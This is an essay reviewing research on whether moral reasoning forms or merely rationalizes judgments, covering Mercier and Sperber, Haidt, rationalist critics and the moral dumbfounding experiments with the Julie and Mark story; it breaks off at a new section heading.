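Ana is equally biased in both cases, but the cases differ in how much harder it is to argue well for a wrong view than for a right one. That difference depends partly on Ben. If he is easily impressed, people with wrong views will nearly always find something that impresses him. Persuasion therefore favors true views only if listeners can tell good arguments from bad.

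### Groups that solve logic problems

The best evidence that listeners can do this comes from problems with a known answer. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get it right alone, but when the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil let people discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% did.

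Mercier and Sperber don't think the others just follow whoever seems cleverest, because in transcripts of such discussions, most people change their minds only once somebody has thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports four experiments that tested whether people follow whoever seems most confident.

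They first gave 42 students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. It is 5 cents, but most people think of 10. After solving each problem, the student read a printed argument for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. The researchers picked it at random from four that other participants had given earlier. Because it was printed, students couldn't hear a tone of voice or see a look of certainty. Students switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, but in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for a wrong one.

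The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married then she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't then Paul is looking at her. But most people say that nobody can tell. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 switched after reading a single argument, and 62 of those could explain why. People who had been very confident were about as likely to switch as the rest. The researchers also gave the same arguments to people working on an altered puzzle, where the argument for "yes" was no longer valid. Only one of 26 accepted it, so people were responding to the logic and not just to the wording.

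In the last two experiments, people discussed problems face to face, where confidence could easily have affected the results. The table shows how many people got each problem right, including the earlier results on the Wason task.

| Problem | Participants | Right alone | Right after group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wason selection task | Adults | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Who is looking at whom | Students | 22% | 63% |
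| Machines making objects | Ten-year-olds | 7% | 31% |
| Textbook arithmetic problem | Ten-year-olds | 13% | 61% |
| Stamp collector's profit | Ten-year-olds | 25% | 56% |

Eleven student groups had at least one member who had already found the right answer, and all 11 adopted it. In four of these groups, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. Three more groups found the answer even though no member had found it alone. Many of the students could then solve new puzzles of the same kind, which they couldn't have done if they had just deferred to someone.

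The results were different for the stamp problem, in which a collector buys a stamp, sells it at a profit, buys it back for more than he sold it for, and sells it at a profit again. People wrongly count the higher price of the second purchase as a loss. Only eight of the 13 groups with a member who had the right answer adopted it, and groups often went with the most confident child. The psychologists Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found something similar when they gave adults a problem about a horse trader. People who were shown the correct sum didn't accept it until somebody explained the mistake in their own. Mercier and Sperber admit that their theory would be in trouble if such cases were common. Many moral disagreements may be more like this problem than like the bat and ball, since a person can be right about Tom without knowing how to show Ben his mistake.

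The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a new compulsory exam. Some students read strong arguments, such as figures showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one, and others read weak ones, such as a graduate student's complaint that undergraduates should have to take exams if he did. Strong arguments persuaded students much more than weak ones when the exam would affect them personally. Whether to require an exam is closer to a moral question than a problem in logic or arithmetic is, because it has no answer sheet, but the researchers decided which arguments counted as strong.

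Mercier and other colleagues attributed equally strong arguments to people whom participants either trusted or distrusted. Trust made no apparent difference to how good participants thought the arguments were. Haidt would expect a difference, since he thinks people look for the truth in what someone says when they already like her. Mercier and Sperber answer that judging a reason is different from openly agreeing with it. An employee may agree with his boss's silly argument, and a party member may loudly reject an argument that secretly bothers her.

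### People who rejected their own arguments

None of these experiments directly compares how strictly people judge their own arguments and other people's, because the arguments themselves differ. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, removed this difference. They asked 237 people online to solve five short logic problems and justify each answer. They then showed them the problems again, with their own earlier answer and somebody else's answer and argument, and invited them to change their minds. But on one problem, they told each participant that she had given an answer she hadn't, and presented her real answer and argument as somebody else's.

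When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. Among the others, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment with 174 people gave nearly the same results (58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones). This time, people had first given a quick, intuitive answer and then justified it. Writing the justification seldom changed their answer, and they were not significantly more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. So people were better at catching their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had written them.

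One reason for caution is that people who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the trick, so the analysis left out many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* mentions the sceptical reading that some of the remaining people weren't paying much attention. Another is that participants who rejected their own argument were sticking with an answer they believed they had given, so some of the 56% may reflect loyalty to that answer. Loyalty alone can't explain why people rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones, but they may have been recognising the right answer as much as judging the argument.

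In terms of Ben's calculation, these studies show that people with right answers to logic problems persuade others much more often than people with wrong ones. To work out the equivalent figures for disputes like the one about Tom, researchers would first have to settle which moral views are right.

### How far Mercier agrees with Haidt

Mercier (2011), in *What good is moral reasoning?*, accepts that intuition guides many moral judgments, that people often reason only to rationalize them, and that they sometimes reason their way to excuses for behaving badly. He thinks his theory explains these findings, because they describe people producing arguments. The theory also implies that people can judge others' moral arguments well, and so should reach better moral views together than alone. Haidt's comparison of the reasoner to a lawyer or a press secretary leaves this out, since it describes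 only the person making the argument.

In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber give an example of how people use excuses. In the 1970s, the psychologist Melvin Snyder and his colleagues asked students to watch an old comedy on one of two screens. A person sat in front of each screen, and one of the two wore heavy metal leg braces. When the screens showed different films, students tended to prefer whichever film let them avoid the person with the braces. When both showed the same film, students had no such excuse and were much less likely to avoid that person. So they needed a reason they could give, even a bad one. Haidt would expect people to look for an excuse, but the experiment also shows that people sometimes behave better when they can't find one.

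Mercier and Sperber disagree with Haidt about whether strong arguments change other people's moral views. In Haidt's best-known interviews, most people kept condemning a harmless case of incest after the interviewer had answered all their reasons. Mercier and Sperber don't think these people were irrational. A person may have a strong intuition that she can't put into words, or believe that people she trusts could answer the argument. In their example, Teiki can't refute his friend's arguments that climate change is a hoax, but he reasonably assumes that climate scientists could. They suspect that gut feelings about incest are unusually stubborn, and that people are more open to argument about most other moral questions. Their main historical example of arguments changing moral views is the British campaign against the slave trade.

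This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people who accept a strong argument count as good listeners, while those who reject it may have sensible grounds that they can't state. Researchers therefore need to establish how strong an argument is before they see whom it persuades, which is easy for the bat-and-ball problem but not for arguments about incest.

### Why would I benefit if you believed what I believe?

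The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, doubts that Mercier and Sperber have explained myside bias. He sees how Ana could benefit from making Ben believe whatever suits her. But myside bias only makes her better at convincing him of what she already believes, and it isn't obvious why that should help her. If she convinces him that the best berries grow by the river, he may pick them before she gets there.

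She might benefit because other people's true beliefs are often useful to her, but Dogramaci argues that this doesn't justify bias. If she and Ben have the same evidence and disagree, she is as likely as he is to have misread it. If she knows that she has more evidence, she should show it to him. If she doesn't know who has more, she will push her view just as hard when she has less. Mercier suggested to him that it works best if both start by assuming they are right and then let listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci doesn't see why this would get at the truth better than if each moved some way toward the other's view at once.

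A better answer is that two biased people can divide the work of finding arguments. In an example from *The Enigma of Reason*, two engineers want to build the best possible bridge, and Ella favours a suspension bridge while Dick favours a cantilever. If each looks only for arguments on one side and then judges the other's arguments, they find everything they need with half the effort. Dogramaci replies that bridges are unusually difficult, whereas most reasons in everyday life are easy to find, and people who miss them usually do so because of myside bias. He also asks why humans didn't evolve to reason well alone, since a hunter-gatherer would surely have benefited from it.

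Morality may provide the benefit Dogramaci is looking for. If Ben comes to agree with Ana about Tom, he will probably back her when she complains. If Tom convinces Ben that people talk loosely in meetings, he gains a defender. A belief about who is in the wrong is partly a belief about whom to support, so a speaker gains directly when others share it. Dogramaci's distinction between what Ana believes and what it would suit her for Ben to believe also matters less here, because people's moral beliefs often favour themselves and their friends.

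This answer doesn't explain moral beliefs that go against the believer's interests, such as the belief that led Benjamin Franklin to free his own slaves, unless he also gained by persuading others to live by the same rule. It also doesn't explain why people are biased about logic problems, where they have nobody to win over, unless a habit that evolved in quarrels carries over to everything else. It is also a problem for Mercier and Sperber, because Mercier thinks that discussion works only if the participants share some incentives. Ella and Dick both want a good bridge, but Tom wants an ally, whether or not he is in the right. If many speakers are like Tom and are good at winning allies, wrong views will have good arguments nearly as often as right ones do, and Ben will learn little by listening.

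### Choosing partners and choosing sides

Dogramaci finds the justificatory function even less clear. If the reasons people give for their actions are often not their real motives, he can't see what anyone gains by hearing them. He also thinks that saying people reason to manage their reputations is like saying they sleep to rest, because neither claim explains how the activity helps them survive or reproduce.

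Accounts based on partner choice can fill this gap. Sperber, Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André argue that a sense of fairness evolved because people can choose whom to work with, and those known to be fair get more and better partners. Tom, the speaker, then benefits from explaining himself, since he may lose future partners if he can't. Ben also benefits from the explanation, even if Tom made it up. If Tom says that whoever presents a proposal may call it "mine", Ben knows what to expect from him and can hold him to the same rule when somebody else presents Tom's work.

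Haidt also thinks reputation explains why people justify themselves, but he emphasises how much a person can gain by merely seeming good. Mercier and Sperber emphasise that the audience is choosing partners and has good reason to detect pretence.

The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban ask instead how bystanders choose sides in other people's conflicts. If everyone backs the stronger party, the strong can do as they like. If everyone backs their friends, quarrels can split a group into evenly matched camps and do a lot of damage. But if everyone backs whoever didn't break a known rule, they all end up on the same side and the fight is short. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that people evolved to make moral judgments because doing so helped them coordinate in this way. On this account, Ana condemns Tom, though he did nothing to her, because she is working out which side everyone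 will take.

DeScioli and Kurzban's theory explains why people announce moral judgments better than it explains why they argue for them. Mercier and Sperber make a similar point in reply to the philosopher Karolina Prochownik, who suggested that people give reasons partly to show which group they belong to. They agree, but note that people can show allegiance just as well by stating an opinion, applauding or wearing a badge. Showing allegiance therefore can't explain why humans have a special ability to produce and judge reasons. Still, bystanders who want to end up on the same side need some reasons to establish what happened and which rule it broke, so both theories may be right, DeScioli and Kurzban's about why people judge each other and Mercier and Sperber's about why they argue about it.

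The two views differ on what will persuade people. Bystanders who only want to be on the same side as everyone else need to know which rule others will apply, and it hardly matters to them whether the rule is good. They would have little use for an argument that a rule everybody accepts is unjust. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a strong enough argument of that kind should still persuade some bystanders, even before anyone else has changed their mind.

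## The rationalist view: reasoning forms and corrects moral judgments

Haidt, Mercier and Sperber focus mostly on what Ana does after she forms a view of Tom. Rationalists also ask where her view came from and whether she can correct it by herself. Most rationalists now accept that people make moral judgments quickly, but they reply that quick judgments may come from earlier reasoning, that people can decide how to look at a case, and that people can notice when they have judged two similar cases differently. Some add that quick judgments result from unconscious reasoning.

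### Reasoning that becomes intuition

In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, a reply to Haidt, the psychologists Pizarro and Bloom (2003) give the example of someone who thinks hard about whether stem-cell research is wrong and makes up her mind. After that, she may answer at once whenever the subject comes up. She might reason her way to one judgment and make a hundred more by intuition, but all of those come from the first. Pizarro and Bloom can therefore accept that people seldom reason about moral questions and still think that reasoning matters a great deal.

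They also think that people have no ready intuition about many moral questions, such as whether graduate students should have a union or how much money to give to charity. They cite the psychiatrist Robert Coles, who recorded the moral struggles of black and white children in the American South during the civil rights movement, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who studied young women deciding whether to have an abortion. Haidt could answer that people can struggle between two feelings without reasoning much, and that such records depend on people's own accounts of their decisions, which he doesn't trust.

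A typical experiment lasts only a few minutes, so it would miss this kind of reasoning. Suppose Ana's quick reactions to people who take undue credit do come from hard thinking she did ten years ago. A psychologist now gives her a story about a man who calls joint work his own, and she condemns him within a second. She condemns him just as firmly when she has to memorise numbers at the same time, although the reasons she gives get worse. Haidt predicted this result for his distraction test, but it shows only that she didn't reason during the experiment. Patterson, Rothstein and Barbey (2012), in *Reasoning, cognitive control, and moral intuition*, argue more generally that researchers who study a judgment only in its immediate context will miss the slower thinking that shaped it.

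In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, the psychologist Cordelia Fine (2006) looks for signs of such thinking in research on prejudice. She describes an experiment by Monteith and Voils, who asked people with little prejudice how they would react to members of certain groups and how they should. Some admitted a gap between the two. Everyone then rated jokes, some of them racist, while a second task distracted them to varying degrees. People who had admitted a gap liked the racist jokes better when they were very distracted, so they apparently needed attention to hold back their first reaction. The others disliked the racist jokes just as much however distracted they were. Fine suggests that these people may once have needed the same effort, and that their disapproval had since become automatic.

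The experiment can't establish this, because Monteith and Voils compared two groups at a single point in time. Those who admitted no gap may never have found such jokes funny. Evidence about vegetarians is a little better. *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* (May and Kumar, 2018) cites studies finding that people who give up meat for moral reasons tend to become disgusted by it, and that they weren't unusually prone to disgust to begin with. Their reasoned belief seems to have come before the gut reaction. Still, vegetarians often befriend other vegetarians, and Haidt would expect them to pick up the disgust from their friends.

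The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017) that people draw on a stable stock of moral intuitions, which reasoning helps them acquire, maintain and correct. In a review of the book under the same title, Alexander (2017) objects that Sauer's evidence mostly shows people setting an intuition aside rather than changing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Similarly, someone who accepts an argument that an act was harmless may stop condemning it while it still feels wrong to her. Alexander adds that when psychologists have tried to reduce people's automatic racial preferences, the effects have worn off within a couple of days.

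If Alexander is right, reasoning still changes people's judgments, and only its effect on their intuitions is in doubt. Haidt instead disputes where moral knowledge comes from. In *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, he counts this among the real points of disagreement and favours innate ideas over learning and reasoning. A quick judgment looks the same whether it came from evolution, friends or a week of hard thought, so rationalists would have to follow people over time to answer him, not just point out that hidden reasoning is possible.

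### Choosing how to look at a case

People can also affect their intuitions by choosing how to look at something. In an experiment that Pizarro and Bloom cite, people watched films of factory accidents. Those told to watch in a detached, analytical way showed less bodily distress than those told only what the films were about. In other experiments, people became more willing to help someone after being asked to try hard to take that person's perspective.

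This resembles the private reflection in Haidt's model, but Pizarro and Bloom point out that the new intuition need not conflict with an earlier one. Ben could decide to consider Mira's side before he has any opinion.

People don't always use this ability to judge better. When researchers told people that they would see a film and then have to decide whether to help the person in it, most preferred an "objective" film to a moving one. After the Second World War, the Belgians hurried to try collaborators because they had learned from the previous war that sentences grew milder as passions cooled. Patterson and colleagues imagine a man whose firm offers him the job of a colleague it has unjustly fired. He tells himself that somebody else will take it if he doesn't, and accepting then looks harmless. He sees the offer in a new way only because he already wanted the job. An intuitionist can say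 that an intuition or a wish usually determines which perspective a person takes.

The best evidence against that reply comes from people who correct a first reaction. Fine describes a study by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock in which a film of a brutal beating made people angry. They then judged defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly than people who had seen a neutral film, and took less notice of mitigating circumstances. But angry participants who expected to explain their judgments to a researcher overcame the effect. This suggests that people can keep irrelevant anger out of a judgment, which supports the rationalist view, though Haidt could point out that these people did it for an audience.

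Other experiments that Fine cites suggest that a wish to be accurate can be enough. Thompson and colleagues exposed people to words for good or bad personality traits and then asked for their impression of somebody. Their impressions followed the words unless they had a reason to be accurate and didn't also have to remember a string of digits, which suggests that resisting the influence took conscious effort. However, they were judging a stranger's personality and had no moral opinion to defend, and Haidt already accepts that people can be fair in such conditions.

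Fine also points out that more than 90% of people report a gap between how they would react to members of stereotyped groups and how they should. She takes this as a sign that people commonly question their own reactions. But the researchers asked for the comparison, so we don't know how often people make it unprompted.

### Greene's dual-process view

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks people have a fast, automatic way of making moral judgments and a slower, controlled one, and that the slower one can override the fast one.

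Greene's main evidence comes from dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to flip a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most think it wrong to save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Greene argues that pushing someone triggers an automatic emotional response, while flipping the switch leaves people free to compare the number of deaths. In his view, people who approve of pushing the man have overridden that response.

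Greene and his colleagues also scanned the brains of people considering harder cases, such as whether to smother your own crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. An area that people use for abstract reasoning was more active in these cases than in easy ones, and more active still when people accepted the killing. The scans were too slow to show whether this activity came before or after the judgment. Fine thinks it came before, because nobody had asked the participants to justify their answers and because justification wouldn't explain the extra activity in those who accepted the killing. Her second reason is weak, because people who have just approved of smothering a baby may have more to justify, even to themselves.

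Greene agrees with Haidt on many points. He thinks people also use reasoning to rationalize their automatic reactions, and he has accused Kantian philosophers of doing so. Patterson and colleagues even count him as a social intuitionist.

Later experiments have cast doubt on Greene's account of how reasoning affects moral judgments. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) reviews experiments that encouraged people to reflect or made it harder for them. Most found no significant effect on moral judgments, and a pooled analysis of the largest group of studies found no evidence that reflection makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In a study described in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), thinking about reasons did have an effect, but it made people more sensitive to moral norms and not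 to consequences. This result fits the rationalist view better than Greene's theory. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene concluded that his theory is right about much but needs revision.

Rationalists may object that a few minutes of reflection is too little to change a moral judgment. If so, experiments of this length can't give them much support either.

### Treating like cases alike

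The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think ordinary people often use a kind of moral reasoning they call consistency reasoning. Someone notices that she has judged two cases differently and looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she can't find one, she is under pressure to change one of the judgments.

Their main illustration is an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a small child drowning. You can easily save her, but doing so will ruin your new suit. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk on. You could also save a child starving in a distant country by giving about as much as the suit cost. Many people think it would be good to give the money but not wrong to keep it.

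You might say that the starving child is far away. You can test whether distance matters in itself by asking whether you would feel just as bound to save a drowning child if you could do it from a thousand miles away. Or you might say that only you can save the child in the pond, whereas millions of people could help the starving one. Singer answers this by adding several other people who stand around the pond doing nothing. If you would still feel guilty about walking on, the number of possible helpers can't be what makes the difference. Each suggestion leads to a new case, and you can use your intuition about that case to judge the suggestion.

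If you can't think of a relevant difference between the cases, you can conclude, as Singer does, that it is wrong to keep the money, or you can conclude that you may leave the child in the pond. You can also keep both judgments and admit that you have no good reason for treating the children differently. Or you can suspect that there is a difference you haven't found, as Mercier and Sperber's Teiki suspects that somebody could refute his friend's arguments about climate change. Logic alone doesn't determine which option is right, because the two judgments concern different children and contradict each other only if there is no relevant difference between the cases. According to Campbell and Kumar, people who revise a judgment give up whichever one seems less tenable, and feelings have a large influence on which one that is.

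Much the same argument applies to eating meat. The philosopher James Rachels argued that people shouldn't eat meat from factory farms because "it is wrong to cause pain unless there is a good enough reason". Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, think that comparing cases often works better than arguing from a principle, because people can apply a principle more strictly to others than to themselves. In their example, a friend who knows that you love dogs compares factory farming to dog fighting. When you say that dogs are intelligent, she tells you a story about how clever pigs are.

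Campbell and Kumar also give an example from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother thought they had to give him up, because the Nazis would murder the family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's place. The thought of strangers handing over Marius appalled her, she could see no relevant difference between the two cases, and the family decided to help Jan.

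Haidt could say that his model already covers this, because Marius's words gave the mother a new feeling and the feeling changed her judgment. But she already loved Marius and felt sorry for Jan. She changed her mind when she saw that she was judging two similar cases differently, and Marius got her to see it by asking a question that she had to think through. His argument would have failed if she had answered that the family in Oslo should hand over Marius too. So consistency reasoning can be reasoning and still work through intuitions. The conversation does support Haidt on one point, since she didn't think of the comparison by herself.

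It is unclear how often people reason this way outside philosophers' examples. The main experimental evidence comes from studies in which people judged both trolley cases, some starting with the footbridge and some with the switch. People who started with the footbridge were more likely to judge the two cases alike. Kumar and May think these people decided it was wrong to sacrifice one person for five, then applied this to the switch as well. Rehren and Blunden reply that other researchers have explained the results without consistency reasoning. The effect is also small. In one of the main studies, seeing the footbridge first changed the average judgment of the switch by half a point on a seven-point scale. Rehren and Blunden know of no research on how often people reason this way in daily life, or on whether the changes in judgment usually last.

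Even if Kumar and May's explanation is correct, the result reflects only partly well on people's moral reasoning. Which cases are alike doesn't depend on the order in which a psychologist presents them, so a perfectly consistent person would reach the same pair of judgments in either order. The participants may have felt pressure to treat like cases alike and still let the order they happened to see determine which judgments they made.

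### Is unconscious inference reasoning?

The philosopher Joshua May, Kumar's co-author, argues that even the quickest moral judgments usually involve reasoning. He and Kumar define reasoning as a process of inference that forms new beliefs from existing ones, whether or not the person is aware of it. This definition excludes some of what the brain does, such as vision, which doesn't start from beliefs.

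Their evidence is that people's quick judgments depend on several facts in an orderly way. If a woman puts sugar in a colleague's coffee thinking it is arsenic, many people say she acted wrongly although nobody got hurt. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and his colleagues gave people dilemmas that varied in whether someone caused harm by acting or by failing to act, whether he intended it or only foresaw it, and whether he touched the victim. Each difference tended to affect people's judgments, but people couldn't always say that it had.

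Guglielmo describes another of Cushman's experiments, about Jenny, who is welding metal in a sculpture class. The stories varied in whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would, and whether she did. People's judgments of how wrong her action was depended on what she wanted and believed, and hardly at all on whether her partner got burned. How much they blamed her depended on all three. In *Reasoning beyond Consequences*, May concludes that inferences like these are not mere post hoc rationalization.

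None of this refutes Haidt's claim that reasoning rarely causes moral judgments, because he, like Mercier and Sperber, uses "reasoning" to mean only conscious reasoning. All three could accept Cushman's results and call the process intuition. According to *Moral Inferences*, a book on the psychology of moral judgment, disagreements over where reasoning begins come from "an inconsistent use of labels".

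But May's argument does affect how much we should trust the reasons people give afterwards. If Ana's immediate disapproval depended on understanding that Tom knew what he was doing, she may be naming the real cause of her judgment when she tells Ben that Tom did it on purpose, even though she thought of the words only when he asked.

Sentimentalists, who think that emotion is essential to moral judgment, can reply that sympathy or anger may pick up on people's intentions without any inference from beliefs. May and Kumar grant that the existing evidence may be too coarse to rule this out.

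### What would tell the two views apart

Both sides now accept that people make many moral judgments quickly, often look for reasons afterwards, and sometimes change a judgment through conscious reasoning. They disagree about how often reasoning changes judgments, and how many of these changes people make on their own. In *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope*, Haidt also rejects the hope that teaching people to reason well will make them behave better.

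The two views lead to different predictions about how people's moral reactions change over several years. Suppose some students think hard about eating meat and decide that it is wrong, but keep the same friends. Pizarro and Bloom should expect many of them to eventually react differently to a steak. Haidt should expect their reactions to change mainly if they start spending time with different people. A study in which people recorded their moral judgments every day could also show how often they change their minds without being prompted.

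Researchers could also test the two views against each other by distracting people as they make moral judgments, if they chose the right questions. On a familiar question, rationalists and Haidt can both expect distraction not to change people's judgments, since earlier reasoning may have become automatic. On a new question with considerations on both sides, rationalists should expect distraction to make judgments worse. Haidt should expect this only where people's first intuitions are weak.

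When a person's reason for a moral judgment fails, rationalists should also expect her to change the judgment more often than Haidt expects. An interviewer can test this in one sitting by rebutting each reason a person gives and seeing whether she changes her mind.

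## Do people judge for the reasons they give?

By 2000, Haidt and two colleagues had interviewed people about their moral judgments. The interviewer kept rebutting people's reasons, and most people kept their judgments anyway. Haidt's team called this moral dumbfounding, which means holding to a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. Both sides still argue about what the team found.

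### Julie and Mark

In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, are travelling together in France. One night they decide to have sex because it might be interesting. She is already on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, gave about 30 students at the University of Virginia several stories, including one about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex. If a student objected that the couple might have a disabled child, the interviewer pointed out that they had used contraception. If a student thought the two would suffer, he pointed out that in the story they didn't. Only 20% of students said at the start that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and 32% said so at the end. Many of the rest ended up saying that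 they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt concluded that the students' judgment came from a flash of revulsion, not from the reasons they gave.

The study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and for almost two decades psychologists had no other direct evidence of dumbfounding. The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the students accepted the interviewer's rebuttals and had told him all their reasons. A student who gave up one reason could have kept the same judgment because of another.

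### Did the students believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, questioned both assumptions. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that sex wouldn't damage the relationship and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the pair or the people close to them.

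The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's team had. Of the 21 who condemned Julie and Mark, none changed their minds, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These results appear to replicate Haidt's, but all 21 also said they couldn't believe the episode would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had given reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as that the episode could have hurt the pair even if it didn't. When the researchers asked students why they had dropped their reasons, most said they had felt pressured to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen.

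In a third study, 53 students filled in surveys several weeks apart. To count as dumbfounded, a student had to condemn Julie and Mark, believe that nobody would be harmed, and accept that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms somebody. Four students met all three conditions. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, one changed her judgment, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

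Feeling sure that Julie and Mark did wrong may make it hard for a student to believe that they will be fine. Haidt proposed the same reversal for beliefs about when life begins. Royzman and colleagues grant that this may have happened, but reply that someone who sincerely expects harm still has a reason to condemn the pair. Their reply is an argument against the claim that these students have no reasons, but not against the claim that their reasons didn't produce their judgments.

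The psychologist Matthew Stanley, with Siyuan Yin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, came closer to testing for a cause. They argued that people may condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, just as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. That reason still holds when the interviewer reminds them that nobody got hurt.

In one study, 636 people read one of two stories online. In one story, two first cousins, Julie and Mark, have sex on a trip. In the other, a lab assistant called Jennifer cooks and eats a piece of a donated body that the lab was about to discard. Some people then read about three ways the events could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three harmless ways the events could have been different, such as the trip being to Switzerland. People who read about the risks rated the cousins' behaviour as more wrong on a seven-point scale (5.04 against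 4.57), and Jennifer's too (6.46 against 6.11).

Thinking about a reason can change this kind of judgment, but here the change was less than half a point. People who read the harmless alternatives still condemned Jennifer almost as strongly as the scale allowed. They may have thought of the risks on their own, or the risks may have had little to do with their judgment.

### Agreeing with a reason and judging because of it

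McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews and then had people do the task on a computer, with no interviewer to press them. Dumbfounding became less common but didn't disappear. About 20% of people in one computer study and 16% in another admitted they had no reason. The figures rise to 32% and 24% if we also count answers such as "it's just wrong".

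The same psychologists then objected to how Royzman and colleagues had ruled people out. In an example from *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020), John suggests going for a swim, and Pat says it's too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition is on, so the place will be packed, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with this reason, but it isn't why he decided to stay at home. Similarly, a student may tick a box saying that incest does harm without having based their judgment of Julie and Mark on that.

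McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to explain their judgment before showing them any arguments. They set a person's answer aside only if she both stated a principle herself and endorsed it when they showed it to her. In a further step, they set aside people who relied on harm only if those people also applied the idea to boxing and to contact sports such as rugby. Finally, they asked on a computer how anything could be wrong with what Julie and Mark did, since they had harmed nobody. One possible answer was "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The table gives the results from the largest of the three studies, which had 502 people.

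| Whose answers the researchers set aside | People remaining | Of these, couldn't think of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a principle about harm or norms | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who both stated and endorsed one | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As above, but for harm only those who also applied it to sports | 345 | 69 (20%) |

There were good grounds for doubting the stricter rule. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 66 endorsed a principle that should have led them to condemn it, so their endorsements clearly hadn't determined their judgments.

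The questions about sports are less convincing. In an earlier study with 111 people, only one consistently stated, endorsed and applied the harm principle, but the researchers defined the principle as the view that any activity in which harm may occur is wrong, which hardly anybody believes. A person can think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship by having sex for fun and still enjoy rugby. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may hold narrower principles about harm, which their questions couldn't detect.

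McHugh and colleagues also point out that Royzman's team reduced the number of dumbfounded students from four to one by confronting them with their inconsistency, which is itself a form of social pressure. But the computer task has a similar problem. Its final question includes the statement that nobody came to harm, so someone who still expects harm has to contradict that statement to give her reason.

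Their later work also makes it doubtful that people who choose "I can't think of a reason" mean it literally. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several stories to people outside the West, most of them students or graduates. Of 42 people in China, 50% chose this answer for at least one of four stories, as did 49% of 181 in India and 39% of 253 in a sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. In the last two groups, people chose it most often for the story in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley (26% and 19%), even though the man's death is an obvious reason to condemn the push. Perhaps these people meant that they couldn't answer the counterarguments they had just read. If so, some of the people who gave this answer about Julie and Mark may have meant the same.

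Researchers have also tried the distraction test that Haidt proposed in 2001. Haidt and Björklund reported that an attention task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments, according to *Moral Dumbfounding*, university lecture notes on the dispute. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) describes a larger experiment, with 1,686 people, in which distraction also made people less likely to give reasons, though according to the lecture notes it was inconclusive about the Julie and Mark case in particular. Haidt predicted these results. But rationalists can expect the same results on a familiar question like incest, about which nearly everybody has had an opinion for years.

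### Defending answers they never gave

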